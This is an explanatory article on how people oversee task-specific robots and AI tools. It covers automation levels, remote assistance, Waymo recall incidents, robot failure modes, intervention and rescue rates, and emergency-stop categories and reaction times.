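# Human oversight of task-specific robots and AI tools

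## What is a narrow robot or AI tool, and what does overseeing it mean?

Human oversight of task-specific robots and AI tools is the work people do to notice, prevent and correct the errors of machines that have one kind of job. These machines include a taxi that drives itself around part of a city, a robotic arm that packs boxes, a cart that carries medicines between hospital wards, and a program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. The person who oversees one may stand beside it, sit at a desk in another city, or check its output the next morning.

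A supervisor is a person responsible for noticing or correcting a machine's errors while it works, either on site or remotely. Someone who only reads the records afterwards oversees the machine but is not its supervisor. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer, used a broader definition in a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), which also includes planning the automatic operation and programming the computer.

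### Task, domain and actions

A description of a narrow machine must include its task, its operating domain and the actions it can take. The operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks that the machine was designed and approved for. Road regulators call this the "operational design domain". California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the state's rules for driverless vehicles, defines it to include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features.

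A hospital delivery robot's task is to carry an item from one door to another. Its domain might be four floors of one building, and its actions are rolling, stopping, calling a lift and unlocking a compartment. A robotaxi's task sounds about as simple, but its domain is a section of a city shared with other street users, and its actions include steering a heavy car at speed. A scan-reading tool has no body, and it receives one kind of medical image and outputs a mark, a score or a place in the doctor's queue.

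A tool's actions determine how long a person has to catch a mistake. A wrong mark on a scan has no effect until a doctor acts on it, perhaps an hour later. A delivery robot moves at walking pace and can usually just stop. A robotaxi that misjudges a gap in traffic may give someone watching over a video link only a second or two to react.

A narrow robot can run general-purpose software. A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes how such policies bring general visual and linguistic knowledge to physical work. The same VLA will attempt a different job if it is given a different instruction. "Narrow" therefore describes the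 use that people have approved, and only sometimes the program. Unlike a purpose-built conveyor, which can do only its own job, a general policy on a general-purpose arm will output some movement for almost any instruction, approved or not.

A system can face unfamiliar conditions even while doing its approved job. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot may recognise a new cup without being able to grip it. A difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it faces in use is called a distribution shift.

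### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is what the machine does without help. Gao and colleagues define it by how much the machine relies on human help to do the task, recover from problems and continue afterwards. Authority is a separate question of who may overrule the machine, and on what.

A robotaxi can have a lot of autonomy while people outside the vehicle hold authority over it. Under California's rules, an emergency official can send a manufacturer a message that closes an area to driverless vehicles, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The passenger may enter a destination but has no role in the driving. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the shared international vocabulary for automated vehicles, allows makers of highly automated vehicles to block people from taking over, because this can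 reduce the risk of a crash. By contrast, a fairly crude scan-reading tool has a lot of authority if a hospital lets it clear scans that no doctor will look at.

A person's role also gives them authority, whether or not they do the job. Under the ISO/SAE definitions, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the speed is still the driver. That is sensible for assigning responsibility, but it means a machine can have an assigned supervisor who isn't supervising it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can cause this.

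### Where the person comes in

Organisations arrange oversight in a few basic ways, and the main difference between them is who has to notice the problem.

One form of oversight requires a person to approve each action before the machine takes it, so the machine can go no faster than the person. In a looser arrangement, the machine acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. This relies entirely on the watcher to notice problems, and people are bad at watching for long.

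When a person steps in only on request, the machine has to detect when it needs help. The person can do other work until a request arrives, so one person can look after several machines. Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous-vehicle safety, told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent requests may be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety. He worried about a vehicle that should have asked for help but did not, and was "driving confused without realizing it". A monitor, which is software that watches a machine at work and raises an alarm when the task appears to be failing, can detect some of the problems that the machine misses.

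The last arrangement is for people to review the tool's work afterwards. Review can reveal patterns that nobody sees in a single run, but it cannot undo harm already done. It therefore suits a tool that reads medical scans much better than a self-driving car, provided the review happens before treatment.

In all of these, an intervention is any human or software action that changes what the machine would otherwise have done. Approving a plan unchanged is oversight, but it isn't an intervention.

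### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put such arrangements in order came from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. People at the time tended to think that a system was either automated or it wasn't, and Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the two proposed their levels to counter that idea. Later authors usually give the scale in roughly this form:

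| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
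| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

Approving each action is level 5. Watching with the power to stop the robot is close to level 6, although a real stop button also works after the movement has begun. Review afterwards fits levels 7 and 8. Answering a robot's requests for help doesn't match any single level, because the robot works at level 7 or above for most of the day, then drops to level 2 or 3 for a minute while somebody picks an option for it.

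A single number also can't show that parts of a job may be automated to different levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A scan-reading tool might be near the top for analysis, since it computes a score with no help, and near the bottom for decision, since the doctor chooses what happens next. It does nothing for action. A delivery robot could be high on all four and still need a nurse's badge to open the compartment. Averaging these into one level would hide where the human check happens, which is what a hospital most needs to know.

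Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A doctor with a scan-reading tool does less searching and more checking of the tool's findings, which takes a different skill.

The levels are useful for describing who does what, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a person and a machine will perform together. Sheridan says in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the levels in the original paper were never intended as guidance for designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed with him that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions differ frustratingly from real-life observations.

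### The vehicle levels and the safe fallback state

The engineering body SAE International maintains a separate scale for road vehicles, from 0 to 5. It sorts systems by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it and detect and respond to events the system doesn't handle. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, gives General Motors' Super Cruise as an example. Its driver must be ready to take over at any moment, with or without a warning, for instance when something falls off the truck ahead. At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task within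 its operating domain and handles its own failures. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, likewise distinguishes driver support, which needs continuous human supervision, from automated driving, which is meant to work without an attentive driver.

Level 3 lies between them. The system does all the driving for a while, but a person must be ready to respond when it signals for help. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal.

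A Level 4 machine, unlike a Level 3 one, is guaranteed to put itself in a safe fallback state when it cannot continue. For vehicles, the standard term for this state is "minimal risk condition", which ISO/SAE define as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In one of their examples, a Level 4 car in a city centre suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and summons help. A Level 3 car may manage the same when a shoulder is free, but its design does not guarantee it.

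The definition requires reduced risk, which is a weaker standard than safety. A vehicle can meet it by stopping in its own lane, even though it is still a hazard to traffic there. Other machines need their own version of the definition. A delivery robot, for example, should not stop where it blocks a fire door, and a scan-reading tool that cannot process an image can return no result and leave the scan in the ordinary queue.

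### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote assistance is information or advice sent from a distance to a machine that keeps control of its own movements. Remote driving is direct control of a vehicle's movements by someone outside it. Wendling, writing for SAE International, gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals the operations centre. Someone there who steers it round with a joystick and a video feed is driving it remotely, while someone who sends an instruction and leaves the car to perform the manoeuvre is giving remote assistance.

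Wendling adds that a car relying on the joystick is Level 3 and one relying on advice is Level 4. But the standard lets a remote person drive a Level 4 vehicle, as long as the vehicle can reach its safe fallback state without that person.

Overseers also differ in how much authority they have. A remote driver can overrule the automated system on steering and speed, according to FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated transport. The entry avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, defines remote driving slightly differently. It counts a person as driving remotely even if they only watch the road from afar so that they can make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. Someone in a control room who is ready to press a stop button would be a remote driver by that definition,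 even if they never touch a steering control.

*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) argues that companies should choose between the two based on the operating domain and the intended uses, and criticises developers for leaning towards whichever is simpler to develop.

Remote assistance can make driving less safe even when the machine does all the driving. Koopman read the industry guidance as leaving full responsibility for safety with the vehicle. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator NTSB, describes a case in Austin, Texas, where bad advice contributed to an error. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to remote assistance to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car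 drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car requested help, as Koopman wanted, but the advice made things worse. Nobody crashed, and the investigation was still open when the account appeared in March.

### One delivery, start to finish

Suppose a nurse on the third floor of a hospital orders a drug from the pharmacy, and a robot delivers it. Several of the human jobs in this example appear on the ISO/SAE list of tasks involved in running a driverless fleet.

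A pharmacist reads the request first and can refuse it or correct the ward it names. Before the robot leaves, a technician confirms that it is fit for service and can hold it back. A dispatcher authorises the trip and can change the route, for example if cleaners have closed a corridor. Each of them can prevent an error before the robot moves.

On the way, anyone in the corridor can press the stop button, and a supervisor with a camera feed can do the same from a desk. Then a parked bed blocks the robot's path, and it waits. After a minute without progress, the monitor raises an alarm and the robot sends a request for help. The supervisor looks at the camera feed and replies that there is room on the left. This is remote assistance, because the robot still plans and makes the movement. If the robot gets wedged anyway, the supervisor may steer it out with a joystick. This is a takeover, an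 intervention in which the supervisor directly controls the machine's movements for a time. If the network drops before any of this can happen, the robot should pull in to the wall and stop with the compartment locked, and a porter will have to find it.

At the ward, the nurse scans a badge, reads the label and can send the drug back. That evening an engineer goes through the log, sees that beds often block that corridor, and changes the map.

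The intervention rate is how often people step in, per task, hour or distance, under a stated definition of stepping in. This trip had one intervention if only takeovers count, two if the advice about the bed also counts, and three if the dispatcher's change of route does too. California has run into the same problem with cars. The state used to require companies to report every deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary ones. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the state dropped the requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement counts only cases where a test driver steps in because a malfunction has stopped the system from driving reliably.

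Even a well-defined intervention rate doesn't measure whether the interventions helped, so two other measures are needed. The retention rate is the share of tasks a machine would have completed alone that it still completes under supervision. The rescue rate is the share of tasks it would have failed alone that it completes under supervision. Suppose a robot would finish 80 of 100 deliveries alone. With a supervisor, it finishes 78 of those 80, because two needless interventions spoiled good runs, and 15 of the 20 it would have failed. Retention is 97.5%, rescue is 75%, and total completion rises from 80 to 93. A supervisor who rescued the same 15 but spoiled 15 good runs would leave the total at 80.

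An ordinary log contains neither rate. Once a supervisor steps in, nobody can see what the robot would have done alone, so measuring the rates requires running comparable tasks with and without the supervisor.

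## Why does a machine with one job still need supervision?

A machine with one job still needs supervision because the job varies more than its name suggests and the machine often cannot detect its own mistakes.

### The Siemens packaging trial

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate one packing step at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. A robot had to take a transparent bag from a bin of similar bags and put it into the empty space in a cardboard box that already held the product. The bag contained a manual and a cable. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

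The team started with π0.5, a pretrained vision-language-action (VLA) model from the company Physical Intelligence, and trained it further on recordings of people steering two robot arms through the job. They also installed fixtures to hold the box and bin in place, and light panels to keep the lighting constant.

About 900 recordings in a laboratory mock-up led the team to simplify the job. People who do it by hand shake the bag to settle the contents and curl it to fit the space. Shaking was hard for the policy to learn, partly because it has no memory of what it has just done, and the operators couldn't curl the bag consistently by remote control. So one arm lifted the bag to let gravity settle the contents, and the other pushed everything down.

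The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. At first they made the job easier by putting fewer bags in the bin, placing each one where the gripper could reach it safely, and settling the contents at one end. They removed these aids over three rounds, and between rounds they recorded extra examples of recovering from mistakes.

| On-site recordings | Conditions | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
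| Round 1 | All three aids | 693 |
| Round 2 | Some bags need repositioning first | 199 |
| Round 3 | No aids; dense piles and scrambled contents | 1,401 |
| Recovery | Failed grasps, double picks, poor placement | 242 |
| Total | About 10 hours | 2,535 |

After each round, the team fine-tuned the policy on everything recorded so far and moved on only once it reached at least 70% success in tests. In the final evaluation, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags, with one minute for each bag. It did this three times, twice without any aids.

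The success rates "did not meet expectations". In the two unaided trials, the robot left some of the bag's contents on top of the product in 65% of failed attempts. It picked up more than one bag in 23%, didn't get the bag fully into the box in 15%, and grasped it badly or not at all in 15%. Some attempts included several of these errors.

Zhu and colleagues don't give success rates, but their failure percentages suggest a possible rate for the last trial. Some types of error occurred in 7.7% of that trial's failures and another in 23%, which matches 1 and 3 out of 13. Thirteen failures among 30 bags would put success near 57%, but 26 failures would fit the same percentages and put it near 13%.

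The fixtures and lights had already removed much of the variation, and most of the rest was in the bags. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which presents a method for testing robot policies, lists eight quantities that vary in ordinary pick-and-place work: friction, mass, balance, size, shape, position, the number of obstacles, and error in the robot's joints. Only four settings of each make 65,536 combinations. The list doesn't include transparency or a cable's hook catching on the manual, as happened at Siemens.

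### Rare situations and distribution shift

Designers cannot list every situation a machine will encounter, and a machine can detect a rare situation and still respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

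Rare situations cause occasional failures, but a distribution shift can immediately make almost every attempt fail. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot arm that had succeeded at 95% of its pick-and-place attempts. After they moved its base, the arm succeeded in only 10 of 30 attempts with a familiar object and 2 of 30 with a new one. Nearly all the successes with the familiar object came when it lay in a position covered by the training. In the other runs, the arm kept missing the grasp.

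A robot's control policy outputs movements for an unfamiliar scene just as it does for a familiar one, so it needs a separate monitor to detect when a scene is unfamiliar. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two warning signals, one better at catching jerky movements and the other at catching endless retries. But Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) note in *FailBench* that monitors which read a policy's internal signals lose accuracy when the lighting, clutter or objects change. A person can spot this problem fairly easily, because the same failure keeps happening.

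### Wrong targets

A machine can also do the wrong thing competently. Kwon and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks they had not been trained on, and one person sorted the failures by type. In about half of the failing instructions, the model misinterpreted a description of position. When told to take "the middle bowl" in a row, for example, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image. In nearly a quarter, it picked the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk.

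Stronger general models may make fewer of these mistakes. Kwon and colleagues cite a test of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as a robot policy. It interpreted tasks well but made errors in lift height, approach angle and timing.

A machine can also pursue the wrong target when two reasonable goals conflict. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses sometimes drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature that kept cars from blocking buses. After an August update changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, it began to calculate that some waiting cars were in the way, and those cars moved off to clear the road. Nobody crashed, but Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour.

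In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave a similar cause for cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. It said the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

Wrong targets are probably the hardest errors for a machine to detect alone, because it is succeeding by its own criteria. Waymo found the school-bus problem through field monitoring and an analysis of why such events had increased. A year later, the regulator was investigating whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

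### Lost track of progress

Many robot control policies don't check whether the last step worked. In one example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot failed to grasp a bowl and then carried its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged.

A system that plans more can still lose track of its progress through a task. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) analyzes 231 failures in simulation. In 79% of them, the system stopped before its time ran out because it reached a limit on planning, gave up or wrongly reported success. Some errors involved moving objects that were already where they belonged.

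Newer general models can do much better on tasks that require memory. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), one succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92%. But in 23 of the 63 failures, the model marked the task complete while the robot's gripper was still closed. In 11 of those, the gripper was still holding the stick it had used to push a cube.

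A robot can detect lost progress by comparing the scene with what a step should have achieved, but for many physical tasks that comparison isn't accurate.

### Poor physical execution

A robot may have the right object and the right plan but still grip too weakly or push too far. In *ATOM-Bench*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five policies in 2,700 attempts on real robots. On average, the policies succeeded in 74% of simple pick-and-place attempts, but in only 20% of attempts at pouring, 16% at pushing and 11% at turning an object to a required position. Poor execution, choosing the wrong object and running out of time together accounted for over 90% of failures.

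Whether a robot can tell what went wrong depends partly on its sensors. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated objects slipping from a gripper because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier using force data identified the cause 99% of the time, compared with about 55% for the best classifier using images. The simulated images didn't show grip strength, weight or friction, so the image classifiers were bound to do worse, but a real camera mostly can't detect these either.

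Software often misjudges whether a task succeeded. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 models recordings of 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. No model got above 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact, where a part can look fully inserted when it isn't. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success. Newer models may be more accurate, but they still can't see details the camera didn't capture.

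### Sensor faults

A camera can go black, or it can freeze and keep sending an old picture. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested both faults on simulated robot arms. With working cameras, the main version of π0.5 completed 95% of one set of tasks. When the wrist camera went black at the start, it completed 21%, and when that camera froze, it completed none.

The arm was also more hazardous with the frozen camera than with a black image. It disturbed other objects in 43% of runs, compared with 5%, and pressed hard on something for a sustained period in 36% of runs, compared with none.

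Software can easily detect a black camera image, but a frozen one looks normal. With a frozen image, the arm's movements for the first 20 steps were almost the same as with a working camera. A check for identical successive frames should catch the fault, but engineers have to add it because the policies kept moving the arm after the image froze.

Suh and colleagues repeated the test on a real robot that put a block into a bowl. The robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the camera overlooking the scene blacked out. In two of those nine, it also touched something it shouldn't have, which the success rate alone doesn't measure.

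### Rules that people change on the spot

Police officers and road workers sometimes override the usual rules. In November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls on one day, and each appeared to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and the other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

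In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a related incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass California police during a rolling roadblock, where patrol cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan was also confused the first time they encountered one, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. Hogan argues that driving is partly social behaviour, so a list of traffic rules can't fully describe it.

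The machine has few ways to detect this kind of error. Its sensors may be working perfectly and the road ahead may be clear, while the only evidence of the new rule is a gesture or the way a police car is moving. If the software doesn't recognise that evidence, nothing triggers a request for help.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps, the steps fail independently, and one failure ruins the job. If each step is 99% reliable, the robot finishes about 61% of jobs (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% it finishes about 95%, so a robot that attempts 200 such jobs a day would still fail at about ten of them.

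Recovery can improve these figures a lot. Let *r* be the share of failed steps that the robot or its supervisor notices and puts right. Each step then ends well with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. For steps that are 99% reliable, the results are:

| Failed steps put right | Reliability per step after recovery | Jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 61% |
| Half | 99.5% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 99.9% | 95% |

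Correcting nine in ten failures helps as much as making every step fail one-tenth as often. It may also be easier, because the robot can still make mistakes as long as a person or another system notices them.

As with the hospital deliveries, though, needless interventions can cancel the gain from supervision. Suppose the supervisor fixes nine in ten failures but also ruins one in every hundred good steps. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 98.9%, and the robot finishes only 58% of jobs, slightly fewer than it would with no supervisor.

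Kwon and colleagues tested a correction in a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave. They applied it to all 50 runs, whether or not the run needed it. The correction fixed 5 of the 9 runs that would have failed (56%), but only 33 of the 41 that would have succeeded still did (80%). The other 8 failed, for a net loss of three successful runs.

In real tasks, a mistake in one step can also make later steps more likely to fail. At Siemens, a bag gripped at a poor angle could later fail to go into the box, and a policy trained to copy people can drift further from familiar situations with each mistake. In tests by Wu and colleagues, π0.5 on a single arm scored an average of 83% on separate skills, counting partial progress, but completed only 16% of tasks that combined them. If each skill succeeded 83% of the time, independently of the others, three in a row would succeed about 57% of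 the time.

The formula's estimate can also be too low. If nearly all the failures happen in one bad layout, the robot will finish more jobs than its average step reliability suggests.

### What a narrow scope makes easier

Some narrow machines work well without anyone watching each movement. Industrial robots have done so for decades, usually behind fences. Parts arrive in the same place every time, and the arm repeats a programmed path and stops when someone opens the gate. It doesn't have to interpret spoken instructions or obey a police officer. Engineers can test the few movements it makes, and stopping is nearly always safe because nobody is inside the fence.

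The danger is greater when people are within reach. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents involving people and robots, in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%. That count doesn't measure how common such accidents are, but it shows why a barrier that cuts the power is so useful.

The Siemens robot had some of the same advantages, though fixtures that hold a box in place can't control the contents of a plastic bag. A badly packed box only needs repacking, so a person at the end of the line could catch most packing errors without watching the robot.

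Limits on a machine's actions are the safety advantage most likely to carry over from factories to other settings. A manufacturer can cap the speed and force of a home robot, and the cap works even when the robot misidentifies what is in front of it. A cap helps less with a robotaxi, because any car that carries passengers at traffic speed can kill someone.

Testing is much harder on a street, or in a kitchen with a toddler in it, because nobody has a complete list of what can vary there. For a pick-and-place job, engineers can write down eight quantities and sample from them. Companies can instead make the operating domain smaller. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo excluded conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, and in November it stopped using freeways. Having a defined domain made these restrictions possible, but people still had to notice the problem and decide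 on the new limits. Testing also has to continue after each update, since Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of buses had not caused this problem before the August release.

Safe stopping is the advantage that weakens most. A home robot that stops while holding a pan of hot oil, or while helping someone out of a chair, may leave that person in more danger. A self-driving car has to stop in the right place and start again at the right time. It is safer to stop before a flooded stretch of road than in the middle of it. In the school bus cases, the cars stopped correctly but then wrongly started moving again.

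## How does a person correct a robot in the middle of a task?

To correct a robot mid-task, a person has to notice the error, stop or slow the robot, work out what went wrong, choose and carry out a fix, check the result and hand back control.

Suppose a robot arm is putting a box of pasta on a shelf. The supervisor sees the arm stop with the box 10 cm above the shelf, guesses that the gripper is about to open, and pauses the robot. The robot has probably misjudged the shelf's height, so the supervisor tells it to keep lowering the box until the box touches the shelf. Once the box is on the shelf, the robot can move on to the next one.

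A supervisor can sometimes act before diagnosing the problem. If somebody's hand is near the gripper, the supervisor should stop the arm first and find out later why the hand was there. But a supervisor who skips the diagnosis may choose the wrong remedy. If the box is slipping because the grip is weak, lowering the arm further might save this box, but the robot will probably drop the next one.

### Handover and hand-back

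A robot may be halfway through a movement when a person takes over, so they need to know what it is holding, what it was about to do, and whether it will keep moving while they think. They also need to know which way it will move when they give a command. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace-safety regulator, warns that a worker can tell a robot to move left and see it move right, for example because the robot hangs from above. A supervisor watching through a camera has the same difficulty when the camera faces the arm.

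Handing control back to the robot can be more dangerous, because the person may be standing in its way. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent a signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and hit the worker. People in a hurry to restart a machine can also overlook where their colleagues are.

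Ending a stop and restarting the robot should be separate actions. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, releasing an emergency-stop button must not restart the robot. Someone has to give a separate start command. On the arm in ABB's *IRB 2600* manual, the operator resets the button and then presses another labelled "Motors On".

A robot can restart safely and still fail the task. If the supervisor has put the pasta on the shelf by hand, a robot that follows a fixed list of steps may go back for the same box. A learned policy that responds only to its current camera images may correctly move on, but it can get stuck if the supervisor left the arm in a position its training didn't cover.

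Kwon and colleagues give a formula for the value of a correction. Let *V* be the chance that the policy, acting alone, finishes the task from a given state. Then:

gain = average of (*V* at hand-back − *V* at the start)

A person correcting a robot only needs to get it to a position from which it can finish the task itself. Suppose a policy finishes a task 10% of the time because it usually gets stuck at a drawer. If a half-second nudge brings the arm to a position from which the policy finishes 90% of the time, the nudge raises the chance of success by 80 percentage points.

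Over many attempts, this gain equals the share of tasks rescued minus the share spoiled, as in the hospital delivery example.

### Forms of intervention

Interventions differ in how much they demand of the person and of the robot.

| Intervention | What the person must do | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Reach a button in time | Stop, and stay stopped until someone resets it |
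| Protective stop | Nothing; a gate switch or light curtain triggers it | Respond to the signal in time |
| Approval or veto | Judge an action before it happens | Show its next action and allow time for an answer |
| Answer to a question | Know or see the answer | Detect that it needs help and ask clearly |
| Spoken correction | Describe the error or the remedy | Turn the words into a suitable movement |
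| Suggested path | Draw or choose a route | Follow the route and still avoid obstacles |
| Physical guidance | Stand within reach and move the arm by hand | Yield to a push and limit its own speed and force |
| Shared control | Steer while the robot also steers | Combine both sets of commands predictably |
| Takeover | Control the whole movement | Obey accurately, then accept the new situation |
| Scene reset | Rearrange the objects | Stay still, then look again before resuming |

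When the supervisor is distracted, a robot that needs approval waits, while one that allows a veto goes ahead. Approval is therefore the better choice for an action that nobody can undo, such as cutting tissue, although it makes every run slower.

Answering a robot's question takes little effort if the question is a good one. Shared control takes more effort than it might seem, because the person has to work out which part of each movement they control. Scene resets are easy to leave out of an intervention count, but putting a dropped cup back on the table is an intervention even if the person never touches the robot's controls.

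Anyone who works within reach of an industrial arm needs a quick way to stop it. DGUV describes a hand-held enabling switch with three positions. The arm can move only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. The usual speed limit for this kind of work is 250 mm/s.

### Stopping safely

Engineers sort stops into three categories by when the motors lose power. The table combines DGUV's definitions with the typical uses listed by Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms.

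| Category | What happens | Typical use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the brakes stop the arm | A fault, or a broken safety limit | The arm may leave its path, and the brakes wear |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to rest, then power goes off | Emergency stop | The drive electronics must still work |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to rest and power stays on | Protective stop | Something must check that the arm stays still |

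A category 0 stop seems safer in one respect, because it doesn't depend on software, but Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can swing away from its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, but if the electronics fail just when someone needs to stop it, the arm could coast or even accelerate. DGUV considers this unlikely, partly because such faults would usually show up in normal production, but still requires a timer that cuts the power. ABB prefers category 1, although it sets category 0 as the default on its arm.

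Cutting power is dangerous when the machine needs power to hold something up. A suction gripper drops its load when the suction stops. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm can fall on a worker if a line leaks and loses pressure.

The humanoid in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) keeps its power during an emergency stop because it would otherwise fall over. The paper tentatively compares this to a category 1 stop, but no machinery standard covers how a legged robot should stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the safe fallback state is a stable stance with both feet on the ground. A humanoid can't reach that stance from every position, so the researchers train a monitor to predict whether the robot could stop safely from its current one.

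### How much time a person has

A robot arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 0.75 m in the 1.5 seconds before a supervisor's correction reaches it. That time might consist of 0.3 seconds for the video to arrive, 0.9 for the supervisor to notice and decide, and 0.3 to press a button and send the signal.

The arm also needs room to brake. If it moves at speed *v*, the total delay is *t* and the arm slows at a constant rate *a*, then:

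stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

With *a* at 2.5 m/s², braking adds 5 cm, for a total of 80 cm. At 250 mm/s the total falls to about 39 cm. Real braking distances also depend on the load and how far the arm is stretched out, and in a category 0 stop, on brake temperature and wear.

In this example, the supervisor could stop an arm heading for the wrong bowl a metre away with 20 cm to spare, but could not protect a hand that appeared 30 cm in front of the gripper, because the arm would reach it in 0.6 seconds. An onboard sensor that triggered the brakes within 0.05 seconds would stop the arm in 7.5 cm.

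People can therefore prevent errors that develop slowly or that the robot shows in advance, such as reaching for the wrong object, skipping a step or repeating a failed grasp. A supervisor who misses the first failed grasp can still stop later attempts. Sudden contact, excessive grip force and loss of balance usually happen too fast for a person to react, so only onboard safeguards can prevent them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, revised in 2025, covers several of these safeguards, including force limits and systems that monitor the robot's distance from people.

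Onboard safeguards also have limited time to work. Safety engineers assume that a person walks or reaches at 1.6 m/s. If a robot takes half a second to stop after someone crosses a light curtain, that person can move 0.8 m before it stops, so the curtain has to be more than 0.8 m from the danger.

The simplest way to give a person more time to correct a robot is to slow it down. Axel Krieger, who led the Johns Hopkins team behind the surgical robot SRT-H, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that his team ran it "quite slow" so that they could intervene. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports a small comparison in which the robot took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon.

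### Correcting a robot with one sentence

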